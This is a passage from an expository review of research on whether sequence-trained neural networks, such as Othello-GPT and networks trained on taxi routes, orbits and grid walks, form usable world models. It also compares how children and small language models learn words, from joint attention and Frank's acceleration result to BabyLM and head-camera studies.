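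Colton Casto, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher proposed in 2025 that the brain's language network extracts only a shallow meaning from a sentence. In their account, understanding it deeply requires passing information to other brain areas, which build a model of the situation, represent what it looks like or connect it to memories. A reader could therefore follow a sentence about a person in a basement looking up at the ceiling without forming any idea of the room. If the next sentence says that a storm has carried off the house above, the reader needs those other areas to work out what the person would see now.

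The idea that people understand language by simulating what it describes is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence for it is indirect. For example, *The Impact of Verb Speed on the Processing of Goal-Oriented Visual Scenes* describes a study in which people looked at a blank screen while listening to sentences. Their eyes moved upwards when they heard "The curtain is rising", as if they were watching it. But their eyes also moved upwards for "The amount is rising", where there is nothing to watch, so an association between the word "rising" and a direction may be enough to explain both movements.

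People both simulate and predict words, and they also use rules and judgements of resemblance, which are neither, so "People simulate, models predict" is a poor description of two kinds of mind. It would more accurately describe two processes within a person, since a reader can predict the next word of a sentence without working out the situation it describes. Bennett could accept this and still hold that GPT-3 had only word prediction. But even if the brain separates the two processes, a language model may not, because a single network trained on text might learn to do both with the same weights.

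## Whether sequence training produces a model of the world behind the sequences

To test whether a network that learns to predict sequences also models the situation behind them, researchers need to know the true state of that situation at every point. Nobody knows this for ordinary text, so they have trained small networks on games, routes and orbits, where a program can compute the state exactly.

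### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of GPT on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of the squares played, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. The input did not specify which squares were neighbours or that there was a board.

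After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not just memorized games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening squares and trained another copy without the games that began there. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

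Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, a much smaller program that reads a fact from a network's internal activity. At each layer, Othello-GPT represents the moves so far as 512 numbers. They recorded these numbers for many positions and trained the probe to tell from them whether each square was empty, black or white, leaving Othello-GPT unchanged. On new positions, the best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% when they attached it to a network with random weights. This comparison matters because a flexible probe might work out the board by itself, even if the network did not represent it.

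The successful probe was a small neural network. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and its activity records whether a disc belongs to the player who is about to move. A black disc is therefore "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. To identify a disc as black, a probe has to combine "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, the probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

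### Editing the board

A probe can find information that the network never uses. In their later paper on defining world models, Li and colleagues point out that one part of a network's activity could contain a world model while the later layers read only from another part. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe can recover the board state even from an Othello network with only one layer, but that result alone does not show whether the network uses this information to choose its moves.

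The way to find out is to change the board inside the network, which is called an intervention. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. The intervention on Othello-GPT works like this:

1. Run the network on the moves so far and stop partway through its layers.
2. Adjust its activity until the probe reports that the black disc is white.
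3. Run the remaining layers, repeating the adjustment at each one, because later layers partly restore the original board.
4. Compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

In the example, black no longer has a disc at the end of the row to trap white discs with. A network that uses its board should stop predicting the move, unless another line makes it legal. The list of moves is unchanged, so any change in the predictions must come from the edit.

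Across 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues found that the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged by the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not recalling similar positions from training. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer.

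This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but weaker evidence that it simulates the game. A person would follow the game by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues note that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because it would need a layer for each move and it has only eight layers for up to 60 moves. It must work out the board from the whole list of moves by some quicker procedure, which they explained only in part.

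Othello-GPT also seems to use shortcuts. From about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does. By then there are fewer empty squares and more of them are legal moves, so a heuristic that ignores much of the board may be enough. But edits to the board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts.

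### Routes through Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a network tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which two players continue until the grid is full. A program that picked columns at random, with no information about the grid, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

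Longer continuations would expose it. If a column has one free space in one grid and ten in another, both grids allow a disc there, but only the second allows two. A theorem about systems with a finite number of states guarantees that, for any two different states, some continuation is allowed from only one of them. Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this theorem. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, and the model should accept the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states. If only one of those states allows a continuation, the model should accept it only after the sequence that leads to that state.

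They applied the tests to networks trained on routes between places in Manhattan where real taxi rides began and ended. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from nearly shortest routes and a third from random walks through the streets. The first network gave the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Almost all its turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activity 91% of the time. But it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression, which means it usually accepted different continuations after two routes to the same intersection, even when the destination was the same.

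Vafa and colleagues then sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one, forcing it to take a detour. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of such routes would have no detour (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). The first network's 69% is close to this, which suggests that a single detour usually ruined a route.

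This doesn't contradict the proof that a perfect predictor needs the state, because the proof covers only histories that can occur. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so the first network's training did not determine what it should predict after one. Random walks include every kind of wrong turn. The random-walk network was also larger and had more training data, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the second network was just as large, learned from 31 million routes and did worst of all.

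The same pattern appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games passed both tests and kept making legal moves after forced detours. The one trained on championship games failed, though it had also learned from far fewer games. Championship games and shortest routes are good examples to copy, but they omit most of the situations that can arise.

Even the random-walk network did not have an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues drew the map that its routes implied, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the network's mistakes. The network scored 0.50 on the compression test but handled detours very well, so a poor score on that test does not always mean that a network will perform badly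 in use.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network could track a state for one task and ignore it when it learns another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by examining inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when a few examples fit several rules. Suppose a network has to learn a made-up label for the stories about a door that people toggle. It receives a story with one toggle, labelled "red", and a story with two, labelled "blue". A network that relies on whether the door is open will label a story with three toggles "red", while one that relies on the story's length might choose either label.

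Vafa and colleagues gave every state a random label, trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences and recorded the labels it gave to new ones. They did this with 100 different sets of labels and calculated two measures:

respecting state = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing state = P(different labels | different states).

A network that labelled everything "red" would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second, so a good result requires doing well on both. The labels are random, so even an ideal learner gives two different states the same label half the time. The scores were therefore rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

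Their main example was the motion of planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Planets move little between observations, so guessing that each one stays where it is would also score above 0.998, but the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller.

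For planets, Vafa and colleagues used a version of the test that compares the network with a learner that has the true masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones. They also trained it further to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its outputs. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it did not depend on the distance from the sun. The same program recovered Newton's law from the outputs of a simple learner that had the true state, so the search itself worked.

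In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board. The pretrained transformer was most likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was biased towards the set of legal next moves. This is compatible with the results from the edited boards, because a network can use the board to find the legal moves and then rely mainly on those moves in a new task.

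Random labels are an odd thing to learn, though, because a learner does best by treating every board as unrelated to every other. A person who learned that one board was "red" might reasonably guess that a similar board was red too. Earlier training helped a great deal on a more natural task, telling which colour had more discs. With further training, the transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, against 75% for one that had not. The network had evidently kept useful information about the board beyond the next move.

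### Fitting an ellipse or calculating a force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. Vafa's team had turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometres wide. Each interval got its own token, represented at the start of training by a random list of numbers. The tokens for neighbouring intervals therefore began as unrelated as those for intervals at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network had to learn from the data which intervals were close together.

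The network learned the map of positions only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the true coordinates from the network's tokens, R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A network that doesn't represent distances accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on them. In smaller experiments with a simple oscillation, they found that the map improved with more data and got worse with more intervals. According to the formula they fitted, keeping the map equally good with twice as many intervals takes about 2.2 times as much data.

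Using coordinates instead of tokens avoids this problem but creates another. The network predicts each new position from its own earlier predictions, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens at every amount of data they tried.

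But the network still had not learned Newton's approach. With 100 past positions available, its activity encoded the shape of the orbit almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998 for quantities such as the length and width of the ellipse, compared with about 0.9 for the force. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

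These are two different ways to predict a planet. Johannes Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses, so a network with many past positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve. With only two positions, it can use the approximation

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach by continuing in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the pull of gravity. For example, take units in which a planet at distance 1 from the sun accelerates towards it at a rate of 1. The sun is at (0, 0), the planet is at (1, 0), and 0.1 time units ago it was at (0.995, −0.100). A straight line would take it to (1.005, 0.100). Gravity moves it 1 × 0.1² = 0.01 towards the sun, to (0.995, 0.100), which matches the true circular orbit to three decimal places.

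Newton's method is much closer to simulation in Craik's sense, because it applies a rule of change to the present state. It should also work in new situations, such as when a second star pulls on the planet and the orbit stops being an ellipse. But on ordinary orbits the ellipse method predicted distant positions better, because noise in any one position matters less when the method uses 100 of them. Training to predict therefore did not favor Newton's method until Liu and colleagues removed the data that the ellipse method needs.

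So their reply supports part of the original criticism. A network can predict orbits extremely well without Newton's law, and they got something like the law by choosing a restriction they knew would suit it. They also did not repeat the test in which the network learns a new task. Finding the force in a network given two positions is less surprising than it sounds, because if the time step is small, anyone can get the force from a correct prediction by subtracting the position that straight-line motion would give. Li and colleagues call a world model emergent only if no simple function of the output already gives it, and this model of the force comes close to failing that condition. Intervening on the force inside the network would give better evidence.

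Other researchers change what the network has to predict. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes methods in which a transformer also predicts its own later internal states. This applies LeCun's idea to token sequences.

### Walkers on a grid

Othello networks seem to group boards by their legal next moves, but a network can keep more of the state than it needs to predict the next step. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports on tiny transformers that learned to predict a random walker on a square grid. The walker starts at the centre and moves one square left, right, up or down at each step. In the simplest version, it must be back at the centre after exactly 20 steps. Its position and the number of steps it has taken are enough to predict its next move.

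In another version, obstacles allow the walker to move only up or down from three different squares. The next-step probabilities are the same on all three, but the later possibilities differ because one of the squares is the walker's destination. A network trained only to predict the next step could treat the three squares as the same, but the transformers distinguished them.

The network kept detail about position that it didn't need because position is easy to compute. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, took a plain average of the moves so far. The network represented left and right by roughly opposite lists of numbers, and likewise up and down, so opposite moves cancelled out. After right, right, up and left, the average is a quarter of a step right and a quarter up. Multiplying by the number of moves, four, gives the walker's position,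 one square right and one up from the centre. Because a single averaging operation provides the position, dropping the unneeded detail would take extra computation.

Transformers that learned different versions of the walk had nearly identical representations at this stage, and the later layers turned them into predictions for each version. The researchers also trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a limited memory forward. These networks predicted just as well, and the researchers could also read position from their activity, but it was mixed with other information instead of held in a separate stage. How a network represents the state therefore depends on its design as well as its task. The researchers did not test the networks under changed conditions. Working out an Othello board is also much harder than adding up steps.

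### Text models as simulators

Most of these experiments test whether a network represents the present state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team, tested whether language models can predict what an action will change. They used five text environments, including ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks, and WebShop, where it shops online. The model receives the history of actions and responses and must write the environment's next response.

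Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, trained further on tens of thousands of recorded episodes, predicted ALFWorld's responses word for word more than 99% of the time and WebShop's 77% to 79% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only three examples in its prompt, scored 77% in ALFWorld and 57% in WebShop. Exact matching is a harsh standard for a model that has seen few examples of the wording, so some of the gap may come from differences in phrasing.

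A simulator also has to stay accurate over many steps. Li, Wang and colleagues let other AI agents complete tasks in the simulated environments, then repeated the same actions in the real ones. In ALFWorld, with the 7-billion-weight simulator, the repeated actions succeeded 96% as often as the agents did when working directly in the real environment. In WebShop the figure was 67%, mainly because the model could not predict search results. Supplying real search results at the start raised the figure for one agent, GPT-4o, from 56% to nearly 100%.

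As with the street map, the range of the training data mattered. In an experiment on science tasks, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's episodes was unreliable for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which took actions that GPT-4o would not. It scored 49%, compared with 81% when it was trained on episodes from four different agents.

Agents can use such a model to try out an action before taking it, roughly as Bennett's rats seem to use their place cells. A purchase in WebShop ends the task and cannot be undone. When agents could first use the model to check up to four times whether a purchase would succeed, all seven did better, with GPT-4o rising from 29% to 34%. This is good evidence that training on sequences can produce a working simulator. But the researchers trained the model directly on the results of actions and, in ALFWorld, gave it a full description of the starting state. They did not examine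 how it works internally, so it could be using many heuristics that work well together.

### What small models can show about large ones

The experiments suggest that sequence training produces a usable model of the world when the sequences include unusual cases and are easiest to predict by tracking the state of the world. Shortest routes don't include unusual cases. Ordinary orbits don't meet the second condition if the state is defined by Newton's mechanics, because an ellipse predicts them at least as well.

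Small networks are useful because researchers know the true state and control all the training data. Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce a world model that a network uses, so training a language model to predict text does not rule one out. Accurate predictions do not guarantee the model a physicist would want, however, as the orbit network shows. We cannot infer from either result how often large language models have world models.

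In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including larger networks such as LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. Li and colleagues describe an older example from ordinary text, a 2017 network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether the writer was pleased, and researchers could make the network write negative or positive reviews by fixing that unit's value. The writer's mood is part of the world behind the text, though a much simpler part than a board. Li and colleagues expect to find only local world models in general-purpose models, which would apply to some kinds of text and not others.

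Tests of large models in 2024 and 2025 fit that expectation. In Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues settled who sat where. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, scoring 0.21 on compression. In the 2025 study, three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, and had to fill in the remaining force values. The models were not told that the values were forces, and most of their answers were poor.

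The small transformer in the orbit test had to discover Newton's law from positions alone, whereas a language model only has to recognise that the law applies, because books and web pages state it outright. Much stronger models have appeared since, but more capability would not remove this difference. A small network's failure to discover a law is therefore weak evidence that a language model lacks it. Even if a language model can recite the law, that is weak evidence that it will use the law on a table of unlabelled numbers.

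## How children and language models learn words

A network can learn the layout of a game board from lists of moves alone. Bennett argues that children learn words differently, by attaching each new sound to something in an inner model they already have. If he is right, children should learn best when they can tell what a speaker is talking about, and a learner that receives only words should need far more of them or learn something different.

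### Shared attention

Psychologists call the situation in Bennett's cup example shared attention or joint attention. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a review of research on infants' gaze, describes it as a caregiver and an infant attending to the same object or event while also attending to each other. The skills it requires, such as pointing and following someone's gaze, develop during the first year. They help the infant work out which of the hundreds of things in a kitchen "cup" refers to.

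Many studies have found that children who share attention better at around age one have better language as toddlers. *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language* cites a meta-analysis suggesting that responding to an adult's attempt to share attention may matter more than starting one. These correlations could arise because some children develop faster in every way, so training studies are more informative. Some programmes that taught shared attention to young autistic children also improved their language, and the improvement depended on progress in shared attention.

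But the correlation between joint attention and language is in some doubt. According to *Developmental Relationships Between Early Vocabulary Acquisition, Joint Attention and Parental Supportive Behaviors*, a recent review by Astor and Gredebäck found that most studies report no relationship. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. In *Capturing Joint Attention*, Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026) applied two scoring schemes to the same videos of 39 one-year-olds playing with a caregiver to see how much the choice matters. Small samples may explain some of the null results. A study of 39 children would miss a true correlation of 0.3 slightly more than half the time at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

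The timing is also a problem for Bennett's account. Infants start to recognise some words between 6 and 9 months, while *Joint attention and exogenous attention allocation during mother-infant interaction at 12 months* places much of the progress in sharing attention between 9 and 12 months. Infants may therefore need only a rough ability to share attention, or none, to learn their earliest words.

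### Words that nobody points out

Children can also learn words from speech that is not meant for them, and in experiments even 18-month-olds have done so. However, Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, note that children often learn overheard words only when the word is relevant to something in view. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite mixed evidence from everyday life. Adults among the Tsimane, a people of lowland Bolivia, seldom speak directly to young children, who learn the language anyway. But studies of children learning English suggest that speech addressed to the child matters a good deal and overheard speech matters little.

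Sentence structure is another source of information. Whenever a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit also flees the fox, so a child can't tell from the scene alone which verb a speaker has used. But a child who hears "The rabbit is daxing the fox" and knows the two nouns can work out that "dax" means something like "flee". The psychologist Lila Gleitman argued in 1990 that children rely on such clues to learn verbs. This fits Bennett's account less well, because the child learns part of the meaning from the arrangement of words, which a language model also receives, though the child needs to know some nouns first.

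Blind children learn to talk without being able to follow a parent's gaze. In 1985 Gleitman and Barbara Landau described a blind girl who raised her hands when someone told her to "look up", while blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces upwards. She had apparently taken "look" to mean exploring with her hands. Her case is evidence against the idea that children need shared gaze to learn words, but it supports Bennett's broader claim that they tie words to what they already know how to perceive or do.

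Children have a word-learning bias that seems to depend on having things to name. When a toddler sees a dog and an unfamiliar object and hears "Look at the dax!", the toddler usually takes "dax" to mean the unfamiliar object, because the dog already has a name. This bias, called mutual exclusivity, appears at around 17 months. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, looked for it in 45 small language models trained on about four million words of speech to children. A typical test mentioned a dog and a ball, continued "that is a dog", and ended with "this is a". A learner with the bias should expect "ball". Instead, naming the dog made the models more likely to predict "dog" again in at least 85% of cases at every model size and length of training.

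The models' predictions were sensible for speech to children, because parents repeat themselves. In this collection, a noun such as "ball" had, on average, a 36% chance of appearing again within the next three sentences. As with Bennett's question about the basement, what someone is likely to say differs from what would be true of the scene. In other studies, networks that learned from speech paired with images developed the bias. The contrast suggests that having objects for words to refer to helps networks develop it, although the 45 models were tiny and their results don't carry over to large ones.

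### The data gap

In an essay included in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that human language does not work the way GPT-3 does. He put GPT-3's training text at half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children "get pretty good after 3 years". He added that children need a social and perceptual setting to make sense of what they hear, and that hearing children of deaf parents do not learn spoken language from radio and television. He also pointed out that the output of a partly trained GPT looks nothing like baby talk.

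Pinker's figure for GPT-3 is slightly high, but this hardly affects the comparison. The blog Babies Learning Language (2023) estimates that GPT-3 was trained on about 400 billion words, counting each of 500 billion tokens as three-quarters of a word. Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or at most 30 to 40 million by age three. GPT-3 was therefore trained on at least 10,000 times as many words as a three-year-old has heard. A 20-year-old who had always heard a million words a month would have heard about 200 million, and ten years of heavy reading would add at most about 100 million. Developers now train models on trillions of words.

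Pinker distinguishes whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does from whether larger models will become more capable. The success of later models therefore doesn't answer his argument, and their larger training sets widen the gap. The point about television especially helps Bennett. Television supplies pictures as well as words, so what these children lack may be a person who responds to them and talks about what they are doing.

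The ratio of 10,000 still exaggerates the difference in learning ability. GPT-3 learned much more than English from its text, and a child learns from much more than words, as LeCun argues by counting in bytes. A fairer test would train a model on roughly the words a child hears and measure how fast it learns the words children learn.

### Accelerating word learning

Frank (2026) compared word learning in children and language models in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. For the children, he used standard word lists on which parents had repeatedly ticked off the words their child said. The records covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, each with at least three completed lists, from three American English collections, one Norwegian and one Japanese.

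The idea behind his model is that every word is a bucket and every hearing of the word adds a drop. The child learns the word when the bucket is full. The question is whether the drops stay the same size as the child gets older. Frank gives each child an ability and each word a difficulty, and writes the probability that the child says the word as

P(says the word) = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty)).

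Ability at age t, in months, is

ability(t) = ξ + κ × log(t/18) + log(H).

Here ξ (xi) is the child's baseline efficiency, H is the number of waking hours in a month, which he sets at 365, and 18 months is a reference age. The exponent κ (kappa) measures acceleration. The odds of saying a word (the probability of saying it divided by the probability of not saying it) equal e^(ability − difficulty). Because ability contains κ × log(t), the odds grow in proportion to t^κ. If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to age, and every drop is the same size. If κ is greater than 1, later drops are bigger.

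For example, suppose a child has an even chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. Doubling the child's age multiplies the odds by 2^κ, which is 2 when κ is 1 and 2,048 when κ is 11.

| κ | 18 months | 20 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 67% |
| 11 | 50% | 76% | 99.95% |

Frank's estimates of κ for the five collections ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and by his model 99.5% of children have a κ above 1. A version with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse, and could account for the same records only by spreading the learning of these words from 5 months of age to 254 months, about 21 years. The acceleration also matches what parents see. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

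Frank then trained copies of GPT-2 from scratch on up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, close to what a three-year-old has heard. For each of about 600 words from the parents' lists, he tracked how the word's surprisal fell during training and fitted a curve whose slope has the same meaning as κ. The slopes clustered around 1, which indicates no acceleration. A model goes through the same text many times in training, which no child does, so he also trained separate models on amounts from half a million words to the full 24 million. These showed no acceleration either.

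A more general measure showed the same contrast. Each doubling of the training text removed about a fifth of the loss that more text could still remove, regardless of how much text the model had already been trained on. For children, the corresponding share grew with age.

Frank measured children by what they say and models by how well they predict, so the two kinds of data are not quite alike. He therefore also fitted the models' type of curve to the children's records, and the children's slopes remained far above 1. The size of κ also depends on when one starts counting a child's experience. If words only begin to matter at nine months, going from 18 to 36 months triples a child's useful experience instead of doubling it. The same rise in the odds then gives an exponent of about 7, which is well below 11 but still far above the models' exponents.

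Frank lists several limits. His evidence comes from how well different formulas fit the records, not from an experiment that changed how children learn. Parents' reports reflect a child's general ability to speak as well as vocabulary. Most children had too few reports to estimate their individual acceleration reliably.

He suggests two main causes. Children's memory and processing speed improve greatly in the first three years, so they get more from each sentence. They also learn how to learn, using familiar words, sentence structure and guesses about what a speaker means to work out unfamiliar words. He thinks simpler explanations are unlikely, because the parents' rate of talking hardly changes as the child gets older, parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to the child's level, and language models do not learn better when they are given easier text first. Richer interaction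 with older children could still contribute.

Neither of the main causes requires mental simulation. A faster memory would help any learner, and a learner that only reads can use sentence structure. Frank's result shows that children and small language models learn words differently, but it doesn't show that simulation is the reason.

It may also not hold for large models. Brown and colleagues reported in 2020 that GPT-3, given the definition of a made-up word in its prompt, could use the word in a sensible sentence. This is much like the preschooler with the ibex, although GPT-3 would not retain the word in the next conversation. Frank acknowledges that such abilities emerge in language models, but typically only after training on far more text than any child receives.

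### Models on a child's ration of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is about twice the roughly 50 million words that children have heard by the age of five, when they process sentences much as adults do. Researchers usually test a model on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and count how often it gives the correct one a higher probability. In Bazin and colleagues' comparison of the results, the best model scored 81% on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 such pairs, after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score close to 90%.

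This somewhat weakens Pinker's argument. If 100 million words are enough to get within a few points of people on these pairs, most of GPT-3's text was not necessary for basic grammar. However, the best model, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Among models trained on 100 million words only to predict the next word, the best score was 75%.

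The models' scores fall sharply on harder constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the "is" of the main clause rather than the first "is" in the sentence. Linguists who believe in innate grammar have long cited such questions as evidence, because children get them right after hearing very few. A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, and it did hardly better than chance at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues found that training on 50 million words did not improve results on questions. Some psychologists and philosophers have said that language models refute the case for innate grammar. Bazin and colleagues reply that the small models' results don't support this claim, though the results don't establish that innate grammar is necessary either.

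They also doubt that the training resembles a childhood. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's text was speech to children, and a winning entry in a later year used none. Many entries were trained on the same text several times. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. Bazin and colleagues were most surprised by how little the kind of text mattered. GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether their 4.3 million words of training text came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. If conversation helps children in a way that an encyclopedia would not, the models are missing whatever makes the difference. It might be something transcripts leave out, such as tone of voice, gestures or the objects around the speakers.

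Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used more realistic text, transcribed from recordings of 20 English-speaking families whose young children wore head-mounted cameras at home. They trained a model on each family's transcripts and another on all of them together, about 2.8 million words. On pairs of sentences testing grammar, GPT-2 models trained on a single family averaged 55%, and the model trained on all 20 reached 67%. Scores on tests of meaning improved much less. The correlation between the models' and people's judgements of how similar two words are rose from about 0.05 to 0.15. On questions about which of two events is plausible in a given situation, the models stayed at chance, 50%, however much of this speech they were trained on.

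Bennett would predict that pattern, since a transcript records all of the word order but not the kitchen where the words were spoken. But 2.8 million words is only about what an average child hears in five months, by Frank's estimate. When Feng and colleagues trained models on up to 200 million words of parent–child dialogue written by GPT-4, scores rose on all the tests, including the one on plausible events. Models can evidently learn some of this from text, at least when the text comes from a source that already has a lot of knowledge about the world.

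A follow-up study suggests that models this small learn mainly which words occur near each other. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Every model predicted new speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes. But about 95% of this advantage came from words missing from the training text, such as names and household terms. A simple program that counts which words follow each sequence of four words produced nearly the same pattern of similarity between homes, with a correlation of 0.91. GPT-2 began to predict new speech better than this program only when its training text reached somewhere between 400,000 and 1.6 million words.

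### Learning from one child's camera

Cameras record what a child sees as well as what people say, so they allow a closer test of Bennett's account. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from one child, who wore a camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained one network on the video frames alone. They then froze almost all of it and trained a second network to match what people said with the frames from the same moment. The loss was lower when a sentence and its own frame had similar representations and mismatched pairs had different ones.

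To test the system, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames, one of which showed a ball. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time across 22 kinds of things, compared with 25% for guessing. Even CLIP, a much more widely trained system, scored only 66.7%, partly because frames labelled "hand" or "floor" usually contain other things too.

Vong and Lake repeated this with automatic transcripts of about 500 hours of video from three children. On a longer list of 41 kinds of things, the best system for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view. Having the systems also predict the next word made no consistent difference.

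The order of training matches Bennett's description closely. The network learned to represent what the child saw, then attached words to those representations. Nobody built in a tendency to follow a parent's gaze, so learning the names of common objects doesn't seem to require one. However, the data may already contain the results of shared attention, because the camera points roughly where the child is facing and parents tend to talk about what their child is looking at. The low score for the third child fits this explanation. The system also does less than Bennett has in mind, because it can recognise a ball in a picture but can't work out where it will roll.

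### Predicting the result of an action

A picture of an open door is not enough to learn the verb "open", because the same picture would fit a door that nobody has touched all day. The verb describes a change. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, asked whether a network learns such words faster if it also has to predict the change. Each of their examples consists of an image from before an action, a sentence describing the action and an image from after it. For "slice the banana", the images might show a whole banana and then a sliced one. A single transformer reads these as a sequence and practises three tasks:

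- **Naming:** predict the sentence from the two images.
- **Forward simulation:** predict the later image from the earlier one and the sentence.
- **Backward simulation:** predict the earlier image from the later one and the sentence.

The network starts with some ability to process images but no language. It predicts internal representations of small image patches instead of pixels, much as LeCun recommends. Ma and colleagues trained it on about 350,000 examples from real videos or about 490,000 in which an image generator had drawn the results. They then measured the surprisal of the verb and the noun after the network had processed both images.

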